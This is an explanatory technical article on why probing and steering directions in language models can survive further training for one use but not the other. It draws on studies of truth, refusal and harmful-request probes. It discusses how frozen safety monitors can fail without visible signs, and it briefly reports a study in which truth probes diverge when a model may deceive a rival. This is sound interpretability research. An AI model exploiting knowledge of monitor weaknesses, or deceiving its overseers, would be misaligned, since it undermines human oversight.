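# Why a concept direction can still be read but no longer steer, or the reverse, after further training of a language model

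## Reading and writing with a direction, and what a new checkpoint changes

A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and does all its computing on them. For many concepts, such as the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of a request, the vectors for texts that have the property lie further along some fixed direction than the vectors for texts that lack it. Researchers can use this direction for reading, or probing, by projecting the model's vectors onto it to get a score for whether the concept is present. They can also use it for writing, or steering, by adding a multiple of it to the vectors while the model runs, which can change what the model does.

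Developers often continue training a model after someone has found a concept direction in it. The old direction may then still work for both reading and steering, for only one of them, or for neither. Understanding why it might work for only one requires some background on how a model computes and how developers train it.

### Layers, positions and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a starting vector, the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. The running total at a token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication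 channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers read from it what earlier layers added.

A layer consists of attention heads, which move information from the residual streams of earlier tokens to those of later ones, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The model computes its next word from the vector at the last position after the final layer. So if a prompt contains a statement and then a question about it, information about the statement can reach the answer only through the positions after the statement.

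An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer and one token position. A direction is a vector in the same space, which researchers treat as representing a concept. It is specific to the layer and position where they found it, so a direction found at layer 15 on the full stop of a sentence may mean nothing at layer 25 or on the last word of the prompt.

### How one checkpoint becomes the next

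A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, produces the base checkpoint. Concept directions form during this stage. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) observed this in a one-layer toy transformer, which first memorized individual facts and much later began to separate true from false statements linearly.

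Post-training comes next, usually in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example dialogues. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely, such as answers a program verifies as correct. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If the student starts from an existing checkpoint, the result is a later checkpoint of that student.

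Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints. OLMo 2 7B has four (base, SFT, DPO and a final one after reinforcement learning). In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared these with similar series. The training stages and their order vary. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one of the three separate lines trained from the OLMo 3 7B base model skips SFT.

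Checkpoints in one line share an architecture, so a direction found in one checkpoint (the source) has the right number of entries for use in another (the target). More importantly, they share a starting point. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. There is thus no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, had to fit a linear map between models before they could transfer a direction. Between checkpoints of one line, people usually skip the map and rely on inherited coordinates, which further training can change.

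### The truth of simple statements

In a standard example, *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote thousands of plain statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", half of them false. They ran these through LLaMA-2 models and recorded activations at the punctuation mark ending each statement, where the model appears to gather information about the whole sentence. One way to get a direction from these activations is to subtract the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones.

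Reading with a direction w means computing the score

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

for an activation h with d entries. A high score counts as "true", a low one as "false". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes that Marks and Tegmark trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words correctly. The direction had evidently captured something broader than arithmetic.

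Writing with a direction v means replacing h by

h + a·v

during the run, where the number a sets the strength and sign of the push. Often w and v are the same vector, but they need not be. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labeled statements, then a third followed by "This statement is:", and shifted the activations at the end of the third. They chose the length of the shift so that, by the probe's own score, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. Then they measured how far the probabilities of the words TRUE and FALSE moved. On their scale 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths.

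Even within one model, how accurately a direction reads a concept is a poor guide to how strongly it steers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference from the city statements scored 0.77 when added to false statements and 0.90 when subtracted from true ones. A direction from logistic regression on the same statements scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish test statements about equally well.

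A direction's label, such as "truth", is also reliable only for the kinds of text the direction has been tested on. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, because truth occupies at least two dimensions.

### Below and above layer L

Splitting the model at layer L, the layer where the direction lives, shows why reading or writing with the direction can fail while the other still works. The layers up to L turn the input x into an activation, h = f(x). The layers above turn that activation into an output, y = r(h), where r is called the readout. The output y might be the log-odds of TRUE against FALSE, which is positive when TRUE is the more likely word and negative when FALSE is. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) split image classifiers this way in *Interpretability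 Beyond Feature Attribution* to measure, for example, how much stripes matter to the classification "zebra".

The reading score is w·f(x). The readout does not appear in it, and one could delete every layer above L without changing a single score. The effect of steering is r(h + a·v) − r(h), and for a small push this is approximately

a·(g·v),

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Each entry of g gives the rate at which the output rises as that entry of h rises. The product g·v is large when v points the same way as g and zero when the two are perpendicular, however cleanly v separates true from false. Laubrock puts the same point geometrically: the effect of a push depends on the angle between the direction and the model's decision boundary, the surface on which its answer switches.

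The product can also be negative. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions in three models that detect a concept very well but suppress it when added. These directions lie in the outputs of single attention heads rather than in the residual stream. Flipping the sign where a diagnostic indicated it was needed improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, so the reversal is systematic.

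In a made-up model with two-entry activations, true statements produce (1, 1), false ones produce (−1, −1), and the log-odds of TRUE are three times the first entry. Reading with the direction (1, 0) separates true from false statements perfectly, giving scores of 1 and −1. Adding twice this direction to a false statement's activation moves the log-odds from −3 to 3 and flips the answer. Two possible successors to this model show what further training can do.

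In one checkpoint, the activations stay the same, but the log-odds are now three times the second entry. The direction (1, 0) reads as well as before, but pushing along it has no effect. In the other, true and false statements produce (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the log-odds are three times the sum of both entries. Reading along (1, 0) now gives every statement a score of zero, so it can't distinguish true from false, but the same push still moves a false statement's log-odds from −3 to 3. Without a push, all three checkpoints give identical answers to every statement.

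The split at layer L is only approximate in real models. The readout is nonlinear, so g depends on the activation where it is evaluated, and a change in the lower layers can weaken steering even if no weight above L has changed. The first-order formula also fails for strong pushes, which can make a model write incoherent text. Because later tokens draw on earlier ones, the readout of a statement in the middle of a prompt includes whatever later positions take from it.

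The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it format and style. If so, post-training should change the readout and leave the lower part mostly intact. Laubrock's results on negated statements ("The city of Bokaro is not in China") partly fit this prediction. Laubrock measured separation with d′, where 0 is chance, negative values mean a reversed order and the ceiling was 4.54. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base checkpoints, fresh probes reached the ceiling, but the models' own answers scored only 0.80 and −0.88, respectively. After SFT, the answers rose to 3.36 and 4.54, and the probes stayed at the ceiling.

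So the answers changed greatly even though the information was available throughout. But each checkpoint had its own new probe, so the results show that the information survived, but not whether an old direction would still have found it. In OLMo 2, SFT also changed how the middle layers represent the statement itself, so further training can alter the representation as well as the answers.

### Four outcomes

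Testing an old direction for both uses in a new checkpoint gives one of four results.

| Outcome | Activations in the new checkpoint | Readout in the new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Both uses survive | The classes still separate along the direction | A push along it still moves the output the intended way |
| Only reading survives | The classes still separate along the direction | A push has little effect, or the reverse effect |
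| Only writing survives | The classes no longer separate along the direction | A push still moves the output the intended way |
| Neither survives | The classes no longer separate along the direction | A push has little effect, or the reverse effect |

A direction may remain partly usable after further training, and the natural comparison is with the native direction, the one that the same method finds in the new checkpoint. Sadeghi and Becker sorted pairs of models from different families similarly. They counted a use as shared if the transferred direction kept at least 80% of the native direction's performance, and as weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, and steering kept less than probing in 11 of 12 pairs. Under these thresholds, nine of the 12 pairs fit none of the four categories. Intermediate results are likely between checkpoints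 too.

The distinction matters in practice because people reuse directions. Keeping a monitor that reads a concept from a model's activations takes less work than rebuilding it after every update, and the same is true of a steering vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports how steering vectors trained for one of the base, instruct and math versions of Qwen2.5 perform on mathematics problems in the others. A frozen probe that can no longer read its concept will still produce scores, and the failure may not be visible in them. Nor can a probe that still works be used to detect that steering has failed.

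Researchers also treat it as evidence about the model when a direction still works after further training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took truth directions from the base checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to its final Instruct checkpoint. On statements about cities, the base model's probe was right 95.9% of the time and the Instruct model's own probe 94.7%. In steering, the base direction scored 0.90 and the Instruct model's own direction 0.88, where 1 is a complete flip of the answer. Du and colleagues concluded that post-training generally preserves the internal representation of truthfulness, and they recommend developing truthfulness methods on a base model and then applying them to the post-trained model.

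These numbers are good evidence that the direction can be reused on similar statements, but the claim about the representation goes beyond what they show. As Laubrock cautions, citing earlier work, a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and a push along a direction can change the output by a route the model doesn't normally take. If the direction still works for both reading and writing, the classes still differ along it and the output still responds to it. Both could be true even if the model's way of judging truth had changed.

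Du and colleagues found that adding the Instruct checkpoint's own refusal direction made it refuse all of 100 harmless requests, while adding the base checkpoint's direction made it refuse only 8%. In the SFT checkpoint, the base direction still produced refusals 85% of the time. Writing with the base direction had therefore largely survived the first stage of post-training, at least for inducing refusals, but failed by the last. They compared the refusal directions by cosine similarity and by steering, but did not run a classification test like the one for truth. Without that test, the Instruct result could belong in either the second or the fourth row of the table, because the base direction may still separate harmful from harmless requests there or may have lost that use as well.

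## Choosing a direction and carrying it to the new checkpoint

Anyone who tests an old direction in a new checkpoint has to decide how to compute the direction, whether to copy it or convert it, and which layer, prompts and scale to use. A poor choice can make reading work while steering fails, or the reverse, even if further training hasn't changed how the model handles the concept.

### Filters and patterns

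The simplest direction is the mean difference between the two classes, Δμ. It leaves out how much the activations vary within each class. If they vary widely along Δμ, many individual scores overlap even when the averages lie far apart. The Fisher discriminant takes this variation into account:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies among texts of the same class and which entries vary together. This direction gives the largest gap between the two classes' average scores relative to the spread of scores within a class.

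The direction that reads best is therefore usually not the one along which the classes differ. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains this for brain recordings. In its simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best reading weights are (1, −1). These weights, which the paper calls a filter, are equally large for both channels, although the second contains none of the signal. The signal's pattern, which gives its strength in each channel, is (1, 0).

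For a single filter w, the pattern is

p = Σₕw / var(w·h),

where Σₕ is the covariance of all activations, with both classes taken together. For the Fisher discriminant, this formula gives a multiple of the mean difference, so the two are the filter and the pattern of the same concept. They are sure to point the same way only if the entries are uncorrelated and vary equally within a class.

In another of their examples, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the two entries are negatively correlated. The best filter is (1, 2), which puts twice as much weight on the entry whose average is the same in both classes. Its d′, the gap between the average scores divided by their standard deviation within a class, is 4.6. Using the mean difference as the filter gives 3.0. Suppose further training kept the averages but reversed the sign of the correlation. The old filter would drop to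 1.8, the mean difference would stay at 3.0, and a new filter, (1, −2), would reach 4.6. So a frozen probe can lose much of its accuracy even though the concept is as readable as before and the class averages still differ along the same line.

In simulations with varying noise, Haufe and colleagues found that patterns were much more stable than filters. They also report that recordings from one person in one session often yield quite different filters but similar patterns. They therefore suggest keeping the old pattern p and using the covariance of the new data, Σₕ, to compute a new filter, which is Σₕ⁻¹p up to scale. This would work between checkpoints only if the pattern has survived the further training. It would require running texts through the new checkpoint to estimate its covariance, but the texts would not need labels.

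### Where reading and steering each work best

Marks and Tegmark's result, that the mean difference steered far better than a trained probe, compared only two directions. Sadeghi and Becker examined the range between such directions in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They had fewer texts than activation entries, and in that case Σ has no inverse. They therefore used a regularized family of directions,

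w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives almost exactly the mean difference, while a small one gives the covariance more influence. They tried 13 values of λ plus the mean difference itself, expressing λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry.

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness (on answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark) and sentiment (on Yelp reviews), using each direction as both a probe and a steering vector. They measured reading by AUC, the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the gap between the model's likelihood for the true answer and for the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

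A direction can appear to steer well because the push is strong enough to disturb everything the model does. To rule this out, the researchers applied each push to 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the push. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers then compared directions at the strengths that produced the same small divergence.

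At the main layer, a little under halfway up each model, the best probes lay between τ and 3τ and had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the range of best steering directions lay further toward the mean difference than the range of best probes, though the two ranges overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was a low layer of LLaMA where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all.

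Using the wrong direction can make steering much weaker. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference. Directions at the probe end of the family have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and under the KL limit, pushes along them could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as pushes along the mean difference.

For sentiment, the best probe direction (λ = τ) steered only 22–54% as strongly as the mean difference when the probe and the steering prompts used the same texts. The two directions had seemed about equally strong in an earlier comparison, but there the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. The best direction for steering is less certain. An intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27–56% for sentiment in the earlier comparison,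 but with matched texts a clear gain remained only in Qwen.

Gemma's mean difference is the most extreme case. It steered both truthfulness and sentiment, although its AUCs were 0.60 and 0.63, not far above chance. If someone carried it to a later checkpoint and measured an AUC of 0.6 there, it would look like a direction that can still steer but can no longer be read, even though it could never be read well. A test across checkpoints therefore needs the direction's reading and steering scores in the source, as well as those of the native direction in the target. To keep both a monitor and a steering vector working, it makes more sense to carry two vectors, a regularized discriminant for reading and something near the mean difference for steering.

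### Copying and mapping

The easiest way to carry a direction is to use the same vector in the new checkpoint. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) took probes for harmful requests from four base models and applied them unchanged to those models' distilled and instruction-tuned successors.

Copying a direction assumes that the two checkpoints use the same coordinates, and how nearly true this is depends on the training. In the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined, activations for the same prompt had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model, so a copied direction would be applied to almost the same activations. Distillation lowered the cosine to between 0.79 and 0.96. Across both kinds of checkpoint, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°.

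If the coordinates have changed, the direction can be converted. Suppose that further training turns every activation h into h′ = Mh, where M is an invertible matrix. A push from h to h + v in the source corresponds in the target to a push from Mh to Mh + Mv, so the steering vector becomes

v′ = Mv.

A probe has to give each text the same score as before. That means w′·Mh = w·h for every h, which requires

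w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw,

the inverse transpose of M times w. If training also adds a constant to every activation, the constant cancels out of the steering rule and shifts all probe scores equally, so the AUC stays the same.

The two rules can send one vector in very different directions. Let M multiply the first entry by 4 and the second by 1/4, and let w and v both be (1, 1)/√2. Then

Mv = (4, 1/4)/√2 and (M⁻¹)ᵀw = (1/4, 4)/√2.

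The dot product of these vectors is 1 and each has length 2.83, so their cosine similarity is 1/8.03, or 0.12. They are nearly perpendicular, although they started as the same vector and each was converted correctly for its use.

Translating back into the source's coordinates shows the effect of using the wrong vector or copying the old one. The table leaves out the common factor 1/√2.

| Vector used in the target | As a probe, it weights the source's entries | As a push, it moves the source's entries by |
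|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged, (1, 1) | 4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 4 |
| Carried as a steering vector, (4, 1/4) | 16 and 1/16 | 1 and 1 |
| Carried as a probe, (1/4, 4) | 1 and 1 | 1/16 and 16 |

Copying the vector unchanged affects reading and steering in opposite ways. If the concept and the output both depend on the first entry, the copied probe reads the concept well, but steering has only a quarter of its old effect. If they depend on the second entry, steering has four times its old effect, but the concept counts for only a sixteenth as much in the probe's score as whatever varies in the first entry. So a change of coordinates can leave a copied direction readable but weak for steering, or the reverse, even if the model still computes exactly the same thing.

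Both rules would give the same vector if M were orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), because the inverse transpose of such a matrix is M itself. If M also stretched all directions equally, the carried vectors would differ only in length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) proved in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that there is no consistent way to turn probes into steering vectors under all invertible changes of coordinates without further structure, such as a fixed notion of length and angle. Probes and steering vectors are easy to confuse because code stores both as lists of d numbers.

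Sadeghi and Becker tested the two rules by carrying directions between their three models. They fitted linear maps on 12,800 neutral texts, with no labels for the concepts. Because the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, the maps have no inverses, so they fitted a separate map each way between models and carried probes with the transpose of the reverse map. The wrong rule worked much worse whenever Gemma was involved. Probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule reached at most 17% of the above-chance AUC of Gemma's own probe, compared with 86–91% under the probe rule. When carried by the steering rule, Gemma's mean difference steered the other two models 62–81% as strongly as their own mean differences did. It hardly steered them when carried by the probe rule. As a control, they carried probes with an orthogonal map, for which the two rules are the same. This did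 about as well as the probe rule in 10 of 12 cases, but clearly worse for sentiment probes carried into Gemma.

When each direction was carried over by its proper rule, mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean differences, while probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUC. Probes kept the larger share in 11 of the 12 pairs, but this measure favors them somewhat because AUC changes little near its ceiling. Measured by d′, probes kept 65–79%, which was the larger share in nine pairs. Only three pairs gave a clear result under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance: two shared both probing and steering, and one shared only probing. The 12 pairs are also far from independent, because they come from just three models and two concepts.

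The evidence suggests that reading tends to transfer better than steering, at least between models of different families. It applies to checkpoints of the same model only by analogy, because those checkpoints share a starting point. The percentages don't predict how much SFT or DPO will weaken a direction.

Copying a concept's old direction into the new checkpoint tests whether a monitor or steering vector built for the old checkpoint still works unchanged, while mapping the direction tests whether it has a working counterpart in the new checkpoint, possibly in different coordinates. If the copied direction fails and the mapped one works, training has changed the coordinates but kept a usable counterpart.

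If the mapped direction fails, the result is harder to interpret because the map may be the cause. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variance in new neutral texts but only 13–47% in the texts about the concepts, so errors in the maps may explain some of the lost steering. Researchers should also avoid fitting the map on labeled examples of the concept. Fitting a map to align the two classes comes close to training a new direction, so its success would be weak evidence about the old one.

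### The final layer and the causal inner product

At the last step of a language model, the difference between a probe and a steering vector follows from the way the model computes probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the formula

P(word y) ∝ exp(c·u_y),

where c is the final activation for the text so far and u_y is a vector the model stores for the word y. A concept such as male versus female then has two directions. One is the shared direction of differences between word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". It works as a probe, since its product with c gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king", up to scale. The other is a direction in the space of c that raises the odds of female words and leaves unrelated choices, such as French or English, alone. That one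 works as a steering vector.

Multiplying all word vectors by an invertible matrix A and all final activations by (A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every probability unchanged. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same for every such version of the model. But the angles between concept directions can differ between versions, so the ordinary cosine between two directions has no guaranteed meaning.

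Park and colleagues propose measuring angles with a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. If C is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary, one such product is

⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹u′.

It also converts a probe w into a steering vector, v = C⁻¹w, where C is the covariance of the word vectors. The Fisher discriminant has a similar formula, but it uses the inverse covariance of the activations to turn a pattern into a probe.

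The conversion worked in LLaMA-2 7B. All but one of the 27 concepts had a consistent direction among the word vectors. Pushing the final activation for "Long live the" from male to female moved "queen" to the top of the predictions and "king" out of the top five. Such pushes generally didn't change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

This method has limits for comparing checkpoints. Many inner products satisfy the perpendicularity requirement, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among them. According to a later critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the perpendicularity they observed occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not, so it is weak evidence that their inner product is the right one. Park and colleagues also didn't address the middle layers, where researchers usually steer. Further training can change the word vectors,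 so anyone using the conversion in a new checkpoint should recompute C.

### What to hold fixed

The usual rule is to use the same layer in both checkpoints, but a layer that is good for reading may be poor for steering. In the LLaMA model that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the best truthfulness probe had an AUC of 0.96 at layer 14 and 0.94 at layer 28, while the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.33 to 0.01. A direction taken from layer 28 would therefore seem readable but unable to steer even before any further training.

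The token position also matters. When Sadeghi and Becker used a direction estimated at the last token but scored each text by its highest-scoring token instead, AUC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. A chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, can cause the same problem without anyone noticing, because it changes which token comes last.

Tsatsos avoided this by giving every model raw text without a template, so that a base model and the models trained from it received identical tokens. This isolates the effect of training, but people normally use chat models with the template, and a direction that works on raw text may not work with the template.

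Small changes to a prompt can alter how strongly a direction steers. When Sadeghi and Becker dropped an instruction from their truthfulness prompts and replaced a space with a line break, the effect of Gemma's mean-difference direction fell from 0.56 to 0.19. If the source checkpoint is tested on raw text and the target checkpoint with a template, a drop of that size can't be attributed to training. Testing each checkpoint in both formats would separate the effect of the format from the effect of training.

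Researchers train many probes on standardized activations, subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For a frozen probe, both numbers must come from the source checkpoint, as they did in Tsatsos's transfers. Recomputing them on the new checkpoint adapts the probe to it, even though this requires no labels.

Standardization is a change of coordinates, so the same two rules apply. Using a standardized probe on raw activations requires dividing each weight by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation entry, while using a standardized steering vector requires multiplying each entry by that standard deviation. Standard deviations of 4 and 1/4 give the example above. Someone who adds a standardized probe's weights directly to raw activations is therefore using the wrong steering vector even in the source checkpoint.

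The effect of a push depends on its length relative to the length of the activations. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, typical activations have a length of about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. They therefore scaled each push to the activation it changed, replacing the activation h with h + a‖h‖w, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and the direction w has length 1. Even so, a = 0.1, the setting they used for LLaMA and Qwen, disturbed Gemma's predictions on neutral text about 100 times as much as it disturbed those of the other two models, so they had to use a = 0.01 for Gemma. If activations grow between checkpoints, a push of fixed length becomes relatively weaker, and steering can seem to fade even though the direction is as good as before.

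## Testing whether the old direction still reads the concept

With the layer, prompts and coordinates settled, a researcher can score labeled texts with the old direction in the new checkpoint and compute an AUC. One number is hard to interpret, though. An AUC of 0.85 might mean that further training damaged the probe, that the probe was never any better, or that no probe could do better on those texts. A fuller test has six steps:

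1. Measure the probe's AUC in the source checkpoint, on texts that played no part in training it.
2. Apply the frozen probe to the same texts in the target checkpoint.
3. Train a new probe on the target's activations, using the same method and training texts.
4. Count how many texts without the concept the frozen probe flags at its old threshold, and reset the threshold if necessary.
5. Train a classifier on the words of the texts alone.
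6. Repeat the test on a dataset from another source.

Comparing steps 1 and 2 shows how much performance is lost by keeping the old probe, and comparing steps 2 and 3 shows how much is gained by retraining it. The loss and the gain can differ because further training can make a concept easier to read. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), truth probes for the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 3 had lower error than those for the base checkpoint, however many labels were available to train the probes.

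Testing the old direction requires a frozen probe, because a refitted probe can succeed by using a different direction, even one perpendicular to the old one. In the made-up model described earlier, one successor kept the truth of a statement only in the second entry. A refitted probe would classify statements perfectly there, but the frozen probe along the first entry could not separate the classes. If only the frozen probe fails, the information has moved to another direction. If both fail, the concept may no longer be linearly readable at that layer, although too few training texts could produce the same result.

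Refitting can also produce a probe that tracks a feature other than the intended concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes trained on trials with an ally and tested on trials with a rival, whom the model may deceive. For one version of the prompt, a frozen and a refitted probe both classified the ally trials perfectly, but on the rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. The refitted probe had apparently learned a feature that coincides with truth only when the model is honest. In a different test, the frozen direction failed, scoring 0.282 against 1.000 after refitting, so neither probe can be assumed to be the right standard for judging the other.

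### Harmful requests in four model families

Tsatsos followed most of this procedure when applying probes for harmful requests from four base models to their distilled and instruction-tuned successors. DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base models on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. The instruction-tuned models are the base models' developers' own chat models.

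The training texts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with alarming words in both classes. For example, it is safe to ask how to kill a Python process but unsafe to ask how to kill a person. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt and trained a logistic regression probe on the averages. The prompts fall into eight groups, each pairing safe prompts with unsafe ones that use similar words. Tsatsos tested on one group at a time and used the other seven to train the probe and choose the layer.

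| Base model | Base AUC | Distilled: frozen | Distilled: refitted | Distilled: rotation | Instruct: frozen | Instruct: refitted | Instruct: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
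| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The frozen probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 from the base models to their successors. Refitting would have added another 0.006 to 0.033, so the successors were slightly easier to read than the base models, and the frozen probes captured only part of that improvement. The truth probe that Du and colleagues carried from Llama-3.1-8B to its Instruct checkpoint retained its performance similarly well.

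The results don't rule out some loss. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval for the change extends down to −0.045, and the true uncertainty is larger because any two of the eight test rounds share six of their seven training groups. The agreement across four model families is more convincing than any single figure.

### What a rotation costs

The rotations in the table are angles between the base model's and the successor's mean differences. A few activation entries are so large that they dominate a raw cosine. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos included. Tsatsos therefore divided each entry by its standard deviation in the base model before measuring the angle. Distillation also rotated directions computed from 38 labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt is longer than the median,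 by comparable amounts.

A simple model predicts how much separation a rotation should cost. Suppose that in the successor each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and that the class averages lie a distance δ apart. The best probe points from one average to the other and achieves

d′ = δ/σ.

A frozen probe at an angle θ to that line captures only the part of the distance that lies along its own direction, δ cos θ. Because the clouds are round, its scores still have standard deviation σ. It therefore achieves

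d′ = (δ/σ) cos θ,

which is a share cos θ of the available separation. For a rotation of 30°, the share is 87%.

Testing this prediction requires converting AUC into d′. The score of a random unsafe prompt minus that of a random safe one has mean d′σ. Its standard deviation is √2·σ, because the variances of independent scores add up. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

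AUC = Φ(d′/√2) and d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If a refitted probe has an AUC of 0.93, its d′ is 2.09. After a rotation of 35°, the frozen probe should keep 82% of that, or 1.71, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.887. Even a rotation of this size should therefore lower the AUC by only about 0.04.

For the distilled models, the measured angles predict shares of 82% to 86%, but the frozen probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95%, in the order of the table. Tsatsos points out that a probe's score depends only on the component of the activation along the probe's weight vector. If further training shifts the class averages perpendicular to that vector, the difference between them changes direction but the scores stay the same.

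Suppose the class averages differ by (2, 0) in the base model and by (2, 1.4) in the successor, so the direction between them turns by 35°. The two entries are uncorrelated, and the first has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A frozen probe along (1, 0) has a d′ of 2 in both checkpoints. A probe refitted on the successor can also use the second entry, and it gains more when that entry is less noisy.

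| Standard deviation of the second entry | d′ of the refitted probe | Share kept by the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.44 | 58% |
| 1 (round clouds) | 2.44 | 82% |
| 3 | 2.05 | 97% |

The same angle can therefore occur with a large or a small gap between the frozen and refitted probes. In all three cases, the frozen probe works exactly as well as it did in the source. Distillation would produce shares of 88% to 98% if it moved the mean difference partly into noisy directions, where the difference adds little to what a probe can read.

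The evidence for this explanation is weak, and Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory. The 95% interval for the difference between the share and cos θ excluded zero only in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the instruction-tuned models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 99%, which was more than predicted in two families and less in the other two. The data do support two narrower conclusions: rotations of up to 35° did little damage, and the size of a rotation was a poor predictor of the change in AUC.

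### Alarming words and actual harm

A probe for harmful requests might have learned to detect little more than alarming words. It would then probably keep working after most kinds of training, since every checkpoint still has to process the words of the prompt, but this would be weak evidence that the model still represents harmfulness. Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier helps to rule out this possibility. The classifier uses no activations, so it gives the same result for every checkpoint.

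Tsatsos trained several of these classifiers on XSTest. The best one, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728. The base models' probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, so they detected more than vocabulary on these prompts.

The base probes' advantage over the text-only classifier was smaller on prompts from OR-Bench, which Tsatsos never used for training. The test set had 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful. The text-only classifier scored 0.640, and the four base probes scored 0.747, 0.669, 0.702 and 0.840. The margin for Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.03, so even though its probe kept working in the successors, this is weak evidence that a representation of harmfulness survived.

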